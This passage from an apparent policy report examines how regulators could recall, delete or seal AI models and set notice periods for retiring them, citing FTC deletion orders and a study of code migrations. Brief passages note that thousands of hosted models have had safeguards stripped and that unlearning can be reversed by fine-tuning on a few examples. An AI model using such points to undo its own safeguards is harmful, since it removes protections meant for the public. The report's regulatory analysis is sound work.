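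The third removal was much faster. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page records that the company released a speech model on August 25, 2025. The model could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four synthetic voices. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced that it had removed the code because people were using the model in ways it had not intended. It also deleted the largest version of the model from Hugging Face. But a programmer had already backed up the code and weights, according to PyPI (2025), a site that distributes Python software. Another copy of the largest version dates from the day before Microsoft's removal, according to the uploader of Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*.

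In the last two cases the model soon reappeared on the same site, apparently because nobody was making the site look for new copies. A legal order could require such searches, so these cases probably understate what a determined regulator could achieve on a single site. They better show how quickly volunteers preserve a model they expect to lose.

### Whom an order can still reach

An agency can also act against the other businesses that people rely on to get or run a model.

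| Who receives the order | Who loses the model | Who can keep using it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | People who need its official downloads, hosted service or updates | Everyone who already has a copy |
| Hosting sites | Casual users, and programs that fetch the weights automatically | People who find a torrent or a copy on another site |
| Cloud providers | Customers who have no suitable machines of their own | Owners of such machines, and customers of foreign providers |
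| Businesses that use the model | Companies that answer to auditors, insurers and customers | Criminals, private individuals and companies abroad |
| App stores | People who use the model through a phone app | People who use it on a website or a computer |

The developer can stop offering the weights and shut down any version it hosts. It can also publish a warning and a repaired version, although Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can make users install it. The agency should get a digital fingerprint of every file in the release, so that other companies can recognise exact copies.

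Many developers are out of regulators' reach, however. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission could tell a Chinese developer to stop supplying a model to the European market, and a US agency with the right powers could order an American hosting site to remove it. But neither could easily stop the developer from offering it on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site.

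A hosting site can block exact copies by comparing fingerprints, but changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. Finding derivatives takes much more work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was hosting more than 6,500 others whose tags indicated that someone had stripped out their safeguards. That count excludes any that their makers didn't label. Researchers are developing ways to tell whether one model descends from another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think these methods can help even though a skilled person can defeat them.

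Cloud providers have the most control over a model when they run it themselves and sell access to it, as Amazon Bedrock does with gpt-oss-120b, because they can quickly remove it from their catalogue. They have less control when a customer rents machines and loads its own copy of the weights. Providers do not normally inspect customers' files, and they might not recognise encrypted or altered weights if they did.

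Ordinary businesses are the easiest users to stop if the law forbids them to use the model. They may not have to stop just because the developer withdraws it. Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT license, a standard copyright license that lets anyone use and share the software, and the person who re-uploaded the largest version maintains that those terms still apply. Even a restrictive copyright license may do little against a determined user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although Meta's terms prohibited it.

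App stores can remove apps built on a recalled model if they can find out which model each app uses. Google can also disable harmful apps already installed on Android phones, which is one of the few ways to reach copies already supplied. The IEEE Spectrum article recommends that app stores remove "nudifying" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, that search engines hide such services, and that payment companies stop serving them. These steps would hurt a commercial service but would not affect someone running the model at home for free.

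How well these measures work depends on the danger. Suppose an open-weight model used in hospitals sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug. Hospitals want to avoid that mistake and have to obey the law, so a warning, a repaired version and a ban on the old one could remove most of the risk. If the danger is that the model helps people design pathogens, the same measures would stop thousands of harmless users from using it but might miss the few who intend harm. Fines on distributors would make the model harder to find, but a terrorist who already had the weights could keep using them.

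### The equipment needed to run a retained copy

A person who keeps the weights of a very large model may not be able to run it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 13 of them. Compressing the weights to half a byte each cuts that to seven but reduces quality somewhat. The smaller model gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100.

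Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from people with substantial resources. If they are right, a recall would be more useful than one would expect from the number of downloads, because most people who have the files could not use them without a cloud provider or another service.

The protection is limited, though. A criminal group needs to rent or buy the machines only once to sell access to thousands of customers. Someone with expertise can also remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't do that themselves. People can also train a smaller model on the large one's outputs. Most recalled models would also be smaller than Kimi K2. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

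### Review before release, or openness first

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterward. Tse and colleagues see this as a reason for stricter safety thresholds for open-weight models. A developer that hosts its model can rely partly on filters and monitoring and can correct mistakes later, while one that publishes the weights has to consider the most dangerous version a skilled person could make from them.

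Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the altered model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biology. Other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI reported that the altered model did not reach its threshold for high capability, and published the original model's weights. A regulator could require the same kind of test, but someone other than the developer should decide whether the result is good enough.

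A review can also approve a release in stages. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, it could still have stopped the release. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents this release as a good example, so the praise is not independent. The sequence would still make sense as a license condition.

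Zhang points out that governments have called restricting the release of weights one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Review also has a technical limit. AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

People who favour open release reply that delay also does harm, because open weights let researchers study a model's internal workings, hospitals keep patient records on their own machines, and small companies adapt a model without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Open weights also help defenders. After American models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company's investigators used a Chinese model to work out what had happened, according to Stan.

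Their other argument, about marginal risk, is that holding back one model achieves little if a similar one soon appears elsewhere. The gap between open and closed models has narrowed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent tests, and Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year from Epoch AI, a research institute. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that open-weight models were getting almost as good as the leading ones.

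The gap also matters for closed models. If an agency takes a hosted model offline because it is unusually good at hacking, the agency may have less than a year before anyone can download a model with similar skills. That could still be enough time to fix many of the software flaws the first model could find. The estimates cover many kinds of task, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be much longer or shorter.

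The argument about similar models is strongest when the model under review is already well behind the best. Review would then delay users' access and protect almost nobody. The argument is weaker for the most capable open-weight model in the world, because there may be no substitute yet and only a few companies could produce one quickly. Reviewing the few releases of this kind seems worth a delay of several weeks. Review would achieve much less if developers in other countries did not face a similar requirement.

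According to Tse and colleagues, a national standards committee in China has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. This is milder than reviewing a model before its release.

A government could also use export controls to forbid its developers to publish the weights of certain models without approval. It would have to act before release, because it cannot usefully control the export of files that people abroad already have.

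### Can a developer keep control of published weights?

Engineers have proposed ways to keep some control over published weights. One is to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips with the right key can run them. If a regulator recalled the model, the company managing the keys would stop issuing keys, and every encrypted copy would eventually stop working. Tse and colleagues call this kind of method promising but note that nobody has demonstrated it on a leading model.

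Locking the weights would also have to work almost perfectly. The chip must decrypt the weights to use them, and if one person extracted them, everybody else could use the unlocked copy. Chipmakers would have to cooperate, and users would lose much of what they value about open weights, such as running a model offline on any machine they like. It might be better to think of locked weights as a more private form of hosting, which could suit a hospital that wants to keep its data on site and can accept that someone else could shut the model off. Locking would not help with weights that are already public.

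Other methods are meant to make the copies people keep less dangerous. Separate filters are not much use because anyone with the weights can run the model without them, as Casper and colleagues point out. Developers have therefore tried to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, people can reverse this by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite work in which as few as ten were enough, none of them related to the dangerous subject.

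Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than adding defences after training. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe it as ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering training data has had mixed results, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. A user can also give the model the missing information in a prompt or let it search the web. The method looks most useful for biology, where developers can leave out specialised material that few users need. It is much harder to apply to hacking, because finding a software flaw takes many of the same skills whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it.

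None of these defences would let an agency recall a model, but an agency could test them before granting a license to publish the model. It could hire experts to put the dangerous knowledge back, and record how many examples, how much computing power and how many days they needed. If a small team could restore the knowledge in an afternoon, the agency should judge the model as if it had no such defence.

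## Ordering a developer to delete a model

A deletion order requires a developer to destroy a model's weights, which it can keep under a suspension, revocation or recall. The best-known orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which has used them against companies that built models with personal data they had no right to use. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement", because disgorgement means giving up what one gained by breaking the law.

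The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and breaches of particular laws, such as the children's privacy law, so it could not order a developer to delete a model simply because the model was good at hacking. The European Commission's powers under Article 93 of the AI Act also do not include deletion, since the article lists restriction, withdrawal and recall but not destruction. A licensing law would need to grant the power to order deletion explicitly.

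### Four FTC orders

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had deceptively obtained Facebook users' data through an app. The *Final Order* required the company to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it, even in part. The company also had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone it had shared the data with. But it had declared bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, according to the FTC, so the order may have had little practical effect.

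Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) recounts that the FTC's January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, introduced the term "Affected Work Product". The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines this as any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of the company's Ever app. Everalbum also had to delete face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe a face, unless the person had agreed to their creation.

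WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-management programme for children called Kurbo. The FTC said WW had collected children's data without properly notifying their parents and getting their consent. The settlement, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), applied the Everalbum wording to models built with that data. A federal court approved the settlement on March 3, 2022 (FTC, 2022).

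The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was more about how the company used its data than how it obtained it. Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

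| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Facebook data, and algorithms or equations derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect, which was 60 days after the FTC served it | Sworn statement within 30 days of the effective date |
| Everalbum | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, face embeddings made without consent, and models | 30 days for the photos and videos, 90 days for the rest | Sworn statements, and a compliance report after a year |
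| WW/Kurbo | Children's data collected without proper consent, and models | 90 days for the models | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | Images, and algorithms or other products developed from them | 45 days for photos and videos, according to HIPAA Journal | Yearly certification by the chief executive, covering the whole order |

None of the four companies fought its order in court. Everalbum gave up its right to judicial review in its settlement, and WW and Rite Aid also settled. These cases therefore give little idea of whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that objected. A developer whose model brought in billions of dollars a year would have much more reason to fight.

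The orders also dealt differently with copies held by third parties. Cambridge Analytica had to identify the recipients, while Rite Aid had to tell its recipients to delete their copies. An order to delete an AI model should require both and make the recipients confirm that they have complied. Even then, an agency might need separate powers over a recipient that refused.

### Deletion orders in 2025 and 2026

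The FTC has since become less willing to use the remedy. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" and said that a remedy has to solve the problem (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). That day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid over its handling of users' data that required no deletion. The FTC had also set aside a 2024 order against the AI company Rytr, partly because it burdened AI innovation (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025). But it has not abandoned deletion entirely, and in June 2026 it ordered an education company to delete data it did not need (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

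The OkCupid case led to the deletion of some models anyway. In 2014 the site gave about 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos, and also confirmed deleting the models it had trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai had held the photos for 12 years by then, so it may already have gotten most of the benefit from them.

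In January 2025 South Korea's data protection authority, the PIPC (2025), ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely each customer was to have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. Alipay had used data on about 40 million users for the model, which the payment company Kakao Pay had sent it without the users' proper consent. The PIPC fined Kakao Pay and Apple, and ordered the model destroyed to deal with what it considered the root cause of the violations. Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions and lost in a Seoul court in June 2026, according to Edaily, but that case was not about Alipay's model.

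The PIPC does not always order a developer to delete its model. In April 2025 it told the Chinese developer DeepSeek to delete data the company had unlawfully sent abroad, but DeepSeek kept its model. European data protection authorities have also focused on the data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. Destroying a scoring model with one commercial use is a much smaller step than destroying a general-purpose model that millions of people rely on.

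Copyright law also lets a US court order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment, under a provision quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Deletion Is Not Infringement* (2025). To have a model destroyed, an author would have to persuade the court that the weights contain a copy of the work or that people can use them to reproduce it.

The largest American copyright settlement did not require the developer to delete any models. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with any copies. It has 30 days to do so from the final judgment or from the end of its duty to preserve evidence, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025). The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Anthropic said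 neither library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. That claim would have weakened a demand to destroy those models.

A German court has come closer to treating the weights as the infringing copy. On July 31, 2026, the court, in Munich, ruled against the AI music company Suno in a suit by the royalty-collecting society GEMA. It ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026). Suno could try to remove the songs from the model or train a new one without them. The judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reported it. GEMA's earlier victory over OpenAI is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

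Copyright owners may not want a model destroyed if they can replace it with one that earns them money. After settling with Warner Music, the AI music company Udio kept its existing system running while it prepared a licensed service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for 'next-generation' AI music platform*.

### What a deletion order has to cover

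An order to delete "the model" could leave the developer with almost everything needed to restore it. During training, engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every day. If the order covers only the finished weights, the developer can load the checkpoint from day 85 and repeat the last five days of training.

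| Item | What happens if the order leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Original weights | The developer can run the model again at once |
| Checkpoints | The developer can use a nearly finished version, or finish training it |
| Backups | Somebody can restore the deleted files, perhaps by accident |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | Most of the original model's abilities survive under other names |
| Models trained on the outputs | Some of its abilities survive in weights that share no file with the original |
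| Training data and code | The developer can train a similar model, though it has to pay for the computing power again |

Some orders should cover only part of the list. If the developer used stolen photos, the order should cover the photos and anything trained on them, but there is no reason to destroy the training code. The developer could also keep any checkpoint saved before the photos entered the training, so that it doesn't have to start over. If the model is dangerous, its training data may still be lawful and useful for other things. The order might then cover only the data that taught the dangerous skill, and forbid the developer to train another model with it.

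Student models, which are trained on another model's outputs, are the hardest to define in a deletion order. The Cambridge Analytica order covered any "work product" that originated even partly from the data, which would probably include a student model. Everalbum's order covered models developed "using" biometric information. An engineer who trained a student on the Everalbum model's answers could argue that the student had never used anyone's photo. An AI order should refer to outputs explicitly. It should also set a minimum amount of output that a student must have been trained on, or a developer might have to destroy a large model because a few of the deleted model's answers were in its training data.

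The FTC has ordered developers to delete models built "in whole or in part" from unlawfully obtained data. That wording is reasonable for a face-recognition model built largely from one app's photos. Applied literally to a general-purpose model trained on trillions of words, it could require destroying the entire model because of a single unlawful document. A better rule would take into account how much the unlawful material contributed to the model, although developers and regulators would often disagree about the amount.

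Deleting fine-tuned derivatives also affects customers who did nothing wrong. Kim points out in *When the Model Retires* (2026) that a customer cannot move its fine-tuned version onto a replacement model, so it has to repeat the tuning.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

The FTC relies mainly on sworn statements, which give executives a good reason to be honest because lying in one is perjury. But an executive can sign in good faith without knowing that an engineer copied the weights to another machine two years earlier. The weights of gpt-oss-120b and some much larger models fit on an ordinary portable drive.

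An inspector can search the developer's servers, but finding nothing there doesn't rule out a copy on a drive in somebody's desk or in an account with a foreign cloud company. Deleting a file from the servers may only remove its entry from an index, leaving the data in place until something overwrites it. Encryption makes erasing the data easier, because a developer that has encrypted every backup with one key can make them all unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. The inspector still has to trust that nobody made an unencrypted copy.

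Everalbum's order let the FTC check compliance by demanding further sworn reports and records within ten days, interviewing any employee who agreed to talk, and posing as a customer. The FTC also said it would publish the company's one-year compliance report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. For a large AI developer, interviews may be the most useful of these, because an employee is more likely than an inspector to know about a forgotten copy of a model.

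An agency should start checking before the deletion. It can compare the developer's list of copies with the records of who downloaded the weights and where they sent them, and ask the developer to explain any discrepancy. It should also keep digital fingerprints of the files and a set of the model's answers. Without these, a suspicious copy that turned up a year later might be impossible to trace. These steps could make the agency fairly confident that the developer was no longer using the model, but could not prove that every copy was gone.

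### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of certain data from a model without destroying the model. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, but few developers could afford to do that often with a leading model. Engineers can reduce the cost by training several smaller models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers. They then have to retrain only the model that used the unwanted data. This is difficult with a large language model, which is normally trained on all its data together.

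Most methods for language models therefore adjust the finished weights. Engineers train the model a little further so that it does badly on the unwanted material but keeps its other abilities. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but the model may have learned only to stop giving the answers.

Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a model on a handful of unrelated examples reversed its unlearning of a dangerous subject. Those examples could not have taught the model the subject again, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

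How much this matters depends on who can change the weights. If a hosted model has unlearned dangerous biology knowledge and customers cannot fine-tune the model, they can't recover that knowledge this way. Unlearning might then be a useful addition to filters, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Unlearning also does not serve the purpose of the FTC's orders well. Everalbum had to delete every model "developed" with the unlawful data, and a model would still fit that description after unlearning the data. A more flexible order might let the developer keep the model if it performed no better than one trained without the data. But somebody would have to train that second model, and the developer could then use it instead. Smaller test models might allow a rough comparison at lower cost.

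Courts also have difficulty deciding what to order. In March 2025 a California judge refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic, partly because their request was too vague. Li (2025), in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, concludes that the obstacle to ordering unlearning is legal, not technical. That seems too optimistic given how easily unlearned knowledge has returned in tests, although the tests mostly concerned dangerous knowledge, and song lyrics might be easier or harder to remove. The Suno judgment makes the difference between removing lyrics and blocking their output important, because a filter that stopped the model from reproducing the six songs might leave them stored in it.

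### Deleting the weights or keeping them sealed

An agency could instead have the weights sealed, meaning that somebody keeps an encrypted copy offline and nobody may run it without permission. The main reason to seal a model is that deleting it can destroy evidence, which a developer with something to hide might even welcome. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, investigators may need to run it again to learn what it did and whether the developer's other models would do the same.

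Deleting data can cause problems in copyright cases. OpenAI deleted two datasets of books in 2022, and its reasons later became part of a dispute over whether it had to disclose its lawyers' advice. In July 2026 a group of newspapers asked a court to penalise the company for allegedly deleting other evidence, according to Copyhype (2026). IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* includes a warning that writers and artists may find it harder to prove misuse if developers delete datasets quickly. The FTC's orders deal with this by letting a company keep material that another law or court requires it to preserve. Everalbum had to describe anything it kept for this reason and delete it within 30 days after the duty to preserve it ended.

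Sealing also protects a developer that wins its appeal. If the agency had already made it delete the weights, the developer would have to pay to repeat the whole training run and might never reproduce the model exactly. If the law required the government to compensate developers for destroyed weights, taxpayers would also pay for the mistake. An agency should therefore rarely order deletion before the last appeal is over.

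Some developers also want to preserve their old models. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of models it retires, according to Kim. A deletion order would override a voluntary commitment like this, whereas sealing would let the company honor it.

The main argument against sealing is that someone could steal the copy, and a stolen copy is almost impossible to recall. Keeping it offline removes the easiest way to steal it, but an employee with access could still take it. The developer could also quietly reuse the model, for example to generate training data for the next one. Having the agency hold the copy would make that harder, but it would accomplish less than when the NRC takes back a reactor's fuel, because the developer might have another copy of the weights. The government might also be tempted to use a model that was unusually good at hacking.

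A court-appointed custodian could reduce these risks. The custodian would hold the encrypted weights, and the agency and the developer would each hold half of the key, so neither could decrypt them alone. Investigators would ask the court for access and run the model on isolated machines, with a record of every request. The developer would delete all its other copies, as under an ordinary deletion order.

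The case for keeping the sealed copy weakens as investigations end and appeals run out, but the risk of theft remains. The order should set a date for destroying it, perhaps 30 days after the last appeal, and anyone who wants to keep it longer should have to persuade the court. The court should demand a much stronger reason for keeping a model that could help someone start a pandemic than for keeping one that infringed the copyright in six songs.

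## Setting the notice period for customers who depend on the model

When an agency withdraws a model, customers who did nothing wrong have to replace it. A notice period gives them time to do that, but it also keeps the model in service. The delay matters little if the model is merely out of date, but if the model helps people break into computer networks, attackers can keep using it until the notice period ends.

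Developers currently choose their own notice periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. Microsoft, which sells many companies' models through its cloud, normally sets a retirement date 18 months after launch and allows no extensions. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to act faster for safety, security or compliance reasons.

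A developer can also shorten a voluntary notice period. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* policy listed at least six months' notice. A license could set a minimum that the developer cannot change, with an exception for emergencies.

### How customers come to depend on a model

Kim studied how public software projects replaced retired models and found that 94% of the changes involved editing source code. Most programmers had therefore written the model's name directly into the program instead of in a settings file. Changing a name takes minutes if someone knows where to look, but in 26% of cases programmers had to edit three or more files.

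The new model may also behave differently. It may reject a setting that the old one accepted, or format its answers in a way that the rest of the software can't read. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint started with 11 models that had passed its checks on matters such as privacy, bias and cost. Two failed because they could not reliably produce the required format. Others were too slow or did not clearly match the old model's accuracy. Verint chose two replacements because the model that worked in every region could not process files.

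Customers also write detailed instructions, or prompts, for a particular model, but these may hinder switching less than customers fear. Verint's old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and attempts to improve it for one of them brought no clear benefit. Verint still had to run tests to learn this, and the result covers only one product. A program that lets a model take actions on its own might be more sensitive to a change of model.

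Customers who have fine-tuned the model depend on it more, because they have to repeat the tuning on another model. Staff experience with the model also increases dependence. A doctor who has used a model for a year may know which of its answers to double-check, and that knowledge may not apply to its replacement.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that dependence grows as more customers adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. Customers and shareholders then have more reason to oppose a withdrawal, and regulators may hesitate too. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's withdrawal of its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could build on either. Fable 5 was similarly new when Anthropic shut it down in June 2026.

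The government can itself depend on a model as a customer, which is why it gave the Defense Department up to six months to phase out Anthropic's models. An official who wanted to withdraw a model that had been on sale for two years could expect objections from other departments as well as from the developer.

### How late customers replace a retired model

Kim measured what happens when developers retire models on schedule. Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved code changes) that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by looking for the model's name alongside a word such as "migrate" or "replace". Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

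Two researchers then independently checked a sample of 300 matched commits. Only 62% were genuine migrations. The rest included commits that updated a list of models, mentioned the name for another reason or switched to the retired model instead of away from it. These false matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so Kim adjusted the results for them. The adjustment raised the share of migrations that came after shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

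A late migration does not always mean a product broke. Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, 40% repaired a live product, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some of the programs may not have been in active use, which would also help explain why only 27% of late migrations came within a month of the shutdown.

In about 8% of genuine migrations, the software hid the error from its users. One dog-breed identifier, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A medical program that failed like this could be more dangerous than one that stopped working, so an agency should require developers to return a clear error and tell customers to check how their software handles it.

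The amount of work depended on how the program used the model. The typical program that only sent prompts needed 6 added lines of code in two files. Programs that let a model use tools needed 63 lines, and those that searched a collection of documents needed 155. Programs with fine-tuned models needed 693 lines across 14 files, although there were only 62 such programs. Counting lines of code also misses much of the work, such as testing the new model and retraining staff.

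Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, after notices of 60 to 114 days. Customers of OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, had one year's notice, and 13% of their migrations were late. The link between longer notice and fewer late migrations is less clear in the figures for individual retirements, before Kim's adjustment for false matches.

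| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Six months' notice did not reliably get customers to move in time. Across 13 retirements, longer notice tended to go with fewer late migrations, but the pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Assistants API is the only retirement in the table with a low share of late migrations, so the case for long notice depends heavily on it.

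### What a longer notice period might achieve

Kim also estimated from the individual commits that the odds of a late migration fall by about three-quarters each time the notice period grows by a factor of about 2.72 (a coefficient of -1.36 per e-fold increase).

Suppose 89% of customers are late with 60 days' notice, and the developer extends the notice to 365 days:

1. The starting odds are 89 late customers to 11 on time, or about 8.1.
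2. The notice becomes 6.08 times as long. The natural logarithm of 6.08 is about 1.81, so this is 1.81 e-fold increases.
3. Multiplying 1.81 by -1.36 gives about -2.46, and e to the power of -2.46 is about 0.086.
4. The new odds are 8.1 × 0.086, or about 0.69. That corresponds to a late share of 0.69 ÷ 1.69, or about 41%.

The same calculation for 180 days gives 64%. These figures assume that the 89% applies to a 60-day notice, but some of Anthropic's notices were longer. If it applied to a 114-day notice, the estimate for a full year would be 62%.

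The observed late share for the Assistants API was much lower than 41%, perhaps partly because replacing it meant rewriting code, which customers have to plan for, whereas they can leave changing a model's name until the last day. OpenAI had also said in March 2025, five months before the formal notice, that it intended to retire the service in 2026, so attentive customers had about 17 months' warning.

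Kim collected the data about a month after the Assistants API shut down on August 26, 2026. Across all the retirements, only 27% of late migrations happened within a month of shutdown. If the Assistants API followed the same pattern, its late share would eventually rise from 13% to about 36%, close to the calculated 41%. But more complete data would probably also reduce the coefficient, so neither figure is a reliable forecast.

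Kim's study is also limited to public code and to changes whose descriptions name the old model. A hospital's private software may have better support, or it may take longer to replace because each new model needs approval. The data are observational. Anthropic gave shorter notice than OpenAI, but their customers may differ in other ways.

These retirements differed from a regulator's order mainly in that they were planned, usually with a recommended successor. Only about 8% of migrations that named a new model were to another company's model. If an agency suspended a developer's whole license, or the successor had the same fault, most customers could not make their usual switch to another model from the same company, and would probably need more time than Kim's figures suggest.

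A firm shutdown date seems to matter as well as a long notice period. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026. Customers left at a steady rate from February to July, with no rush before either date. After three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, weekly migrations jumped to 25 times their earlier level. Customers who expect an extension have less incentive to hurry, so an agency should grant one only for a specific reason.

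Customers also have to know about the deadline. Some in Kim's study learned of a retirement only when their software failed. An email may go to a contractor who left years ago, so Kim suggests putting a warning in the model's responses to customers' software. A developer could also switch the model off for an hour at announced times during the notice period. A company that had forgotten it relied on the model would then find out while it could still get the model back.

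### The users who protested the retirement of GPT-4o

People can become attached to a model as well as dependent on it for work. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but after protests it restored the model within days for paying users. OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts on X, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined categories of topics, reasons and demands, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into them. Of the posts clear enough to classify, about 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o and 48% made a specific demand.

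Among posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Posts could give more than one reason. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. Only 12% called for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better substitute, and about 1% for compensation or another remedy. Longer notice alone probably would not have satisfied most of the protesters.

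Wu's sample cannot show how most users felt, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o, and each account in the sample posted about ten times on average. Wu had also only partly checked the AI models' classification of the posts. One person independently classified 200 posts by the reasons they gave, and agreed moderately to substantially with the models on the main categories. Wu had not yet done this check for the demands.

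In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read a smaller set of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts, written over nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Only 31 posts called the change "forced" or used similar language, but they were more than three times as likely to make claims about users' rights. This fits the idea that people object more when they have no choice, but it does not prove that offering one would have prevented the protest.

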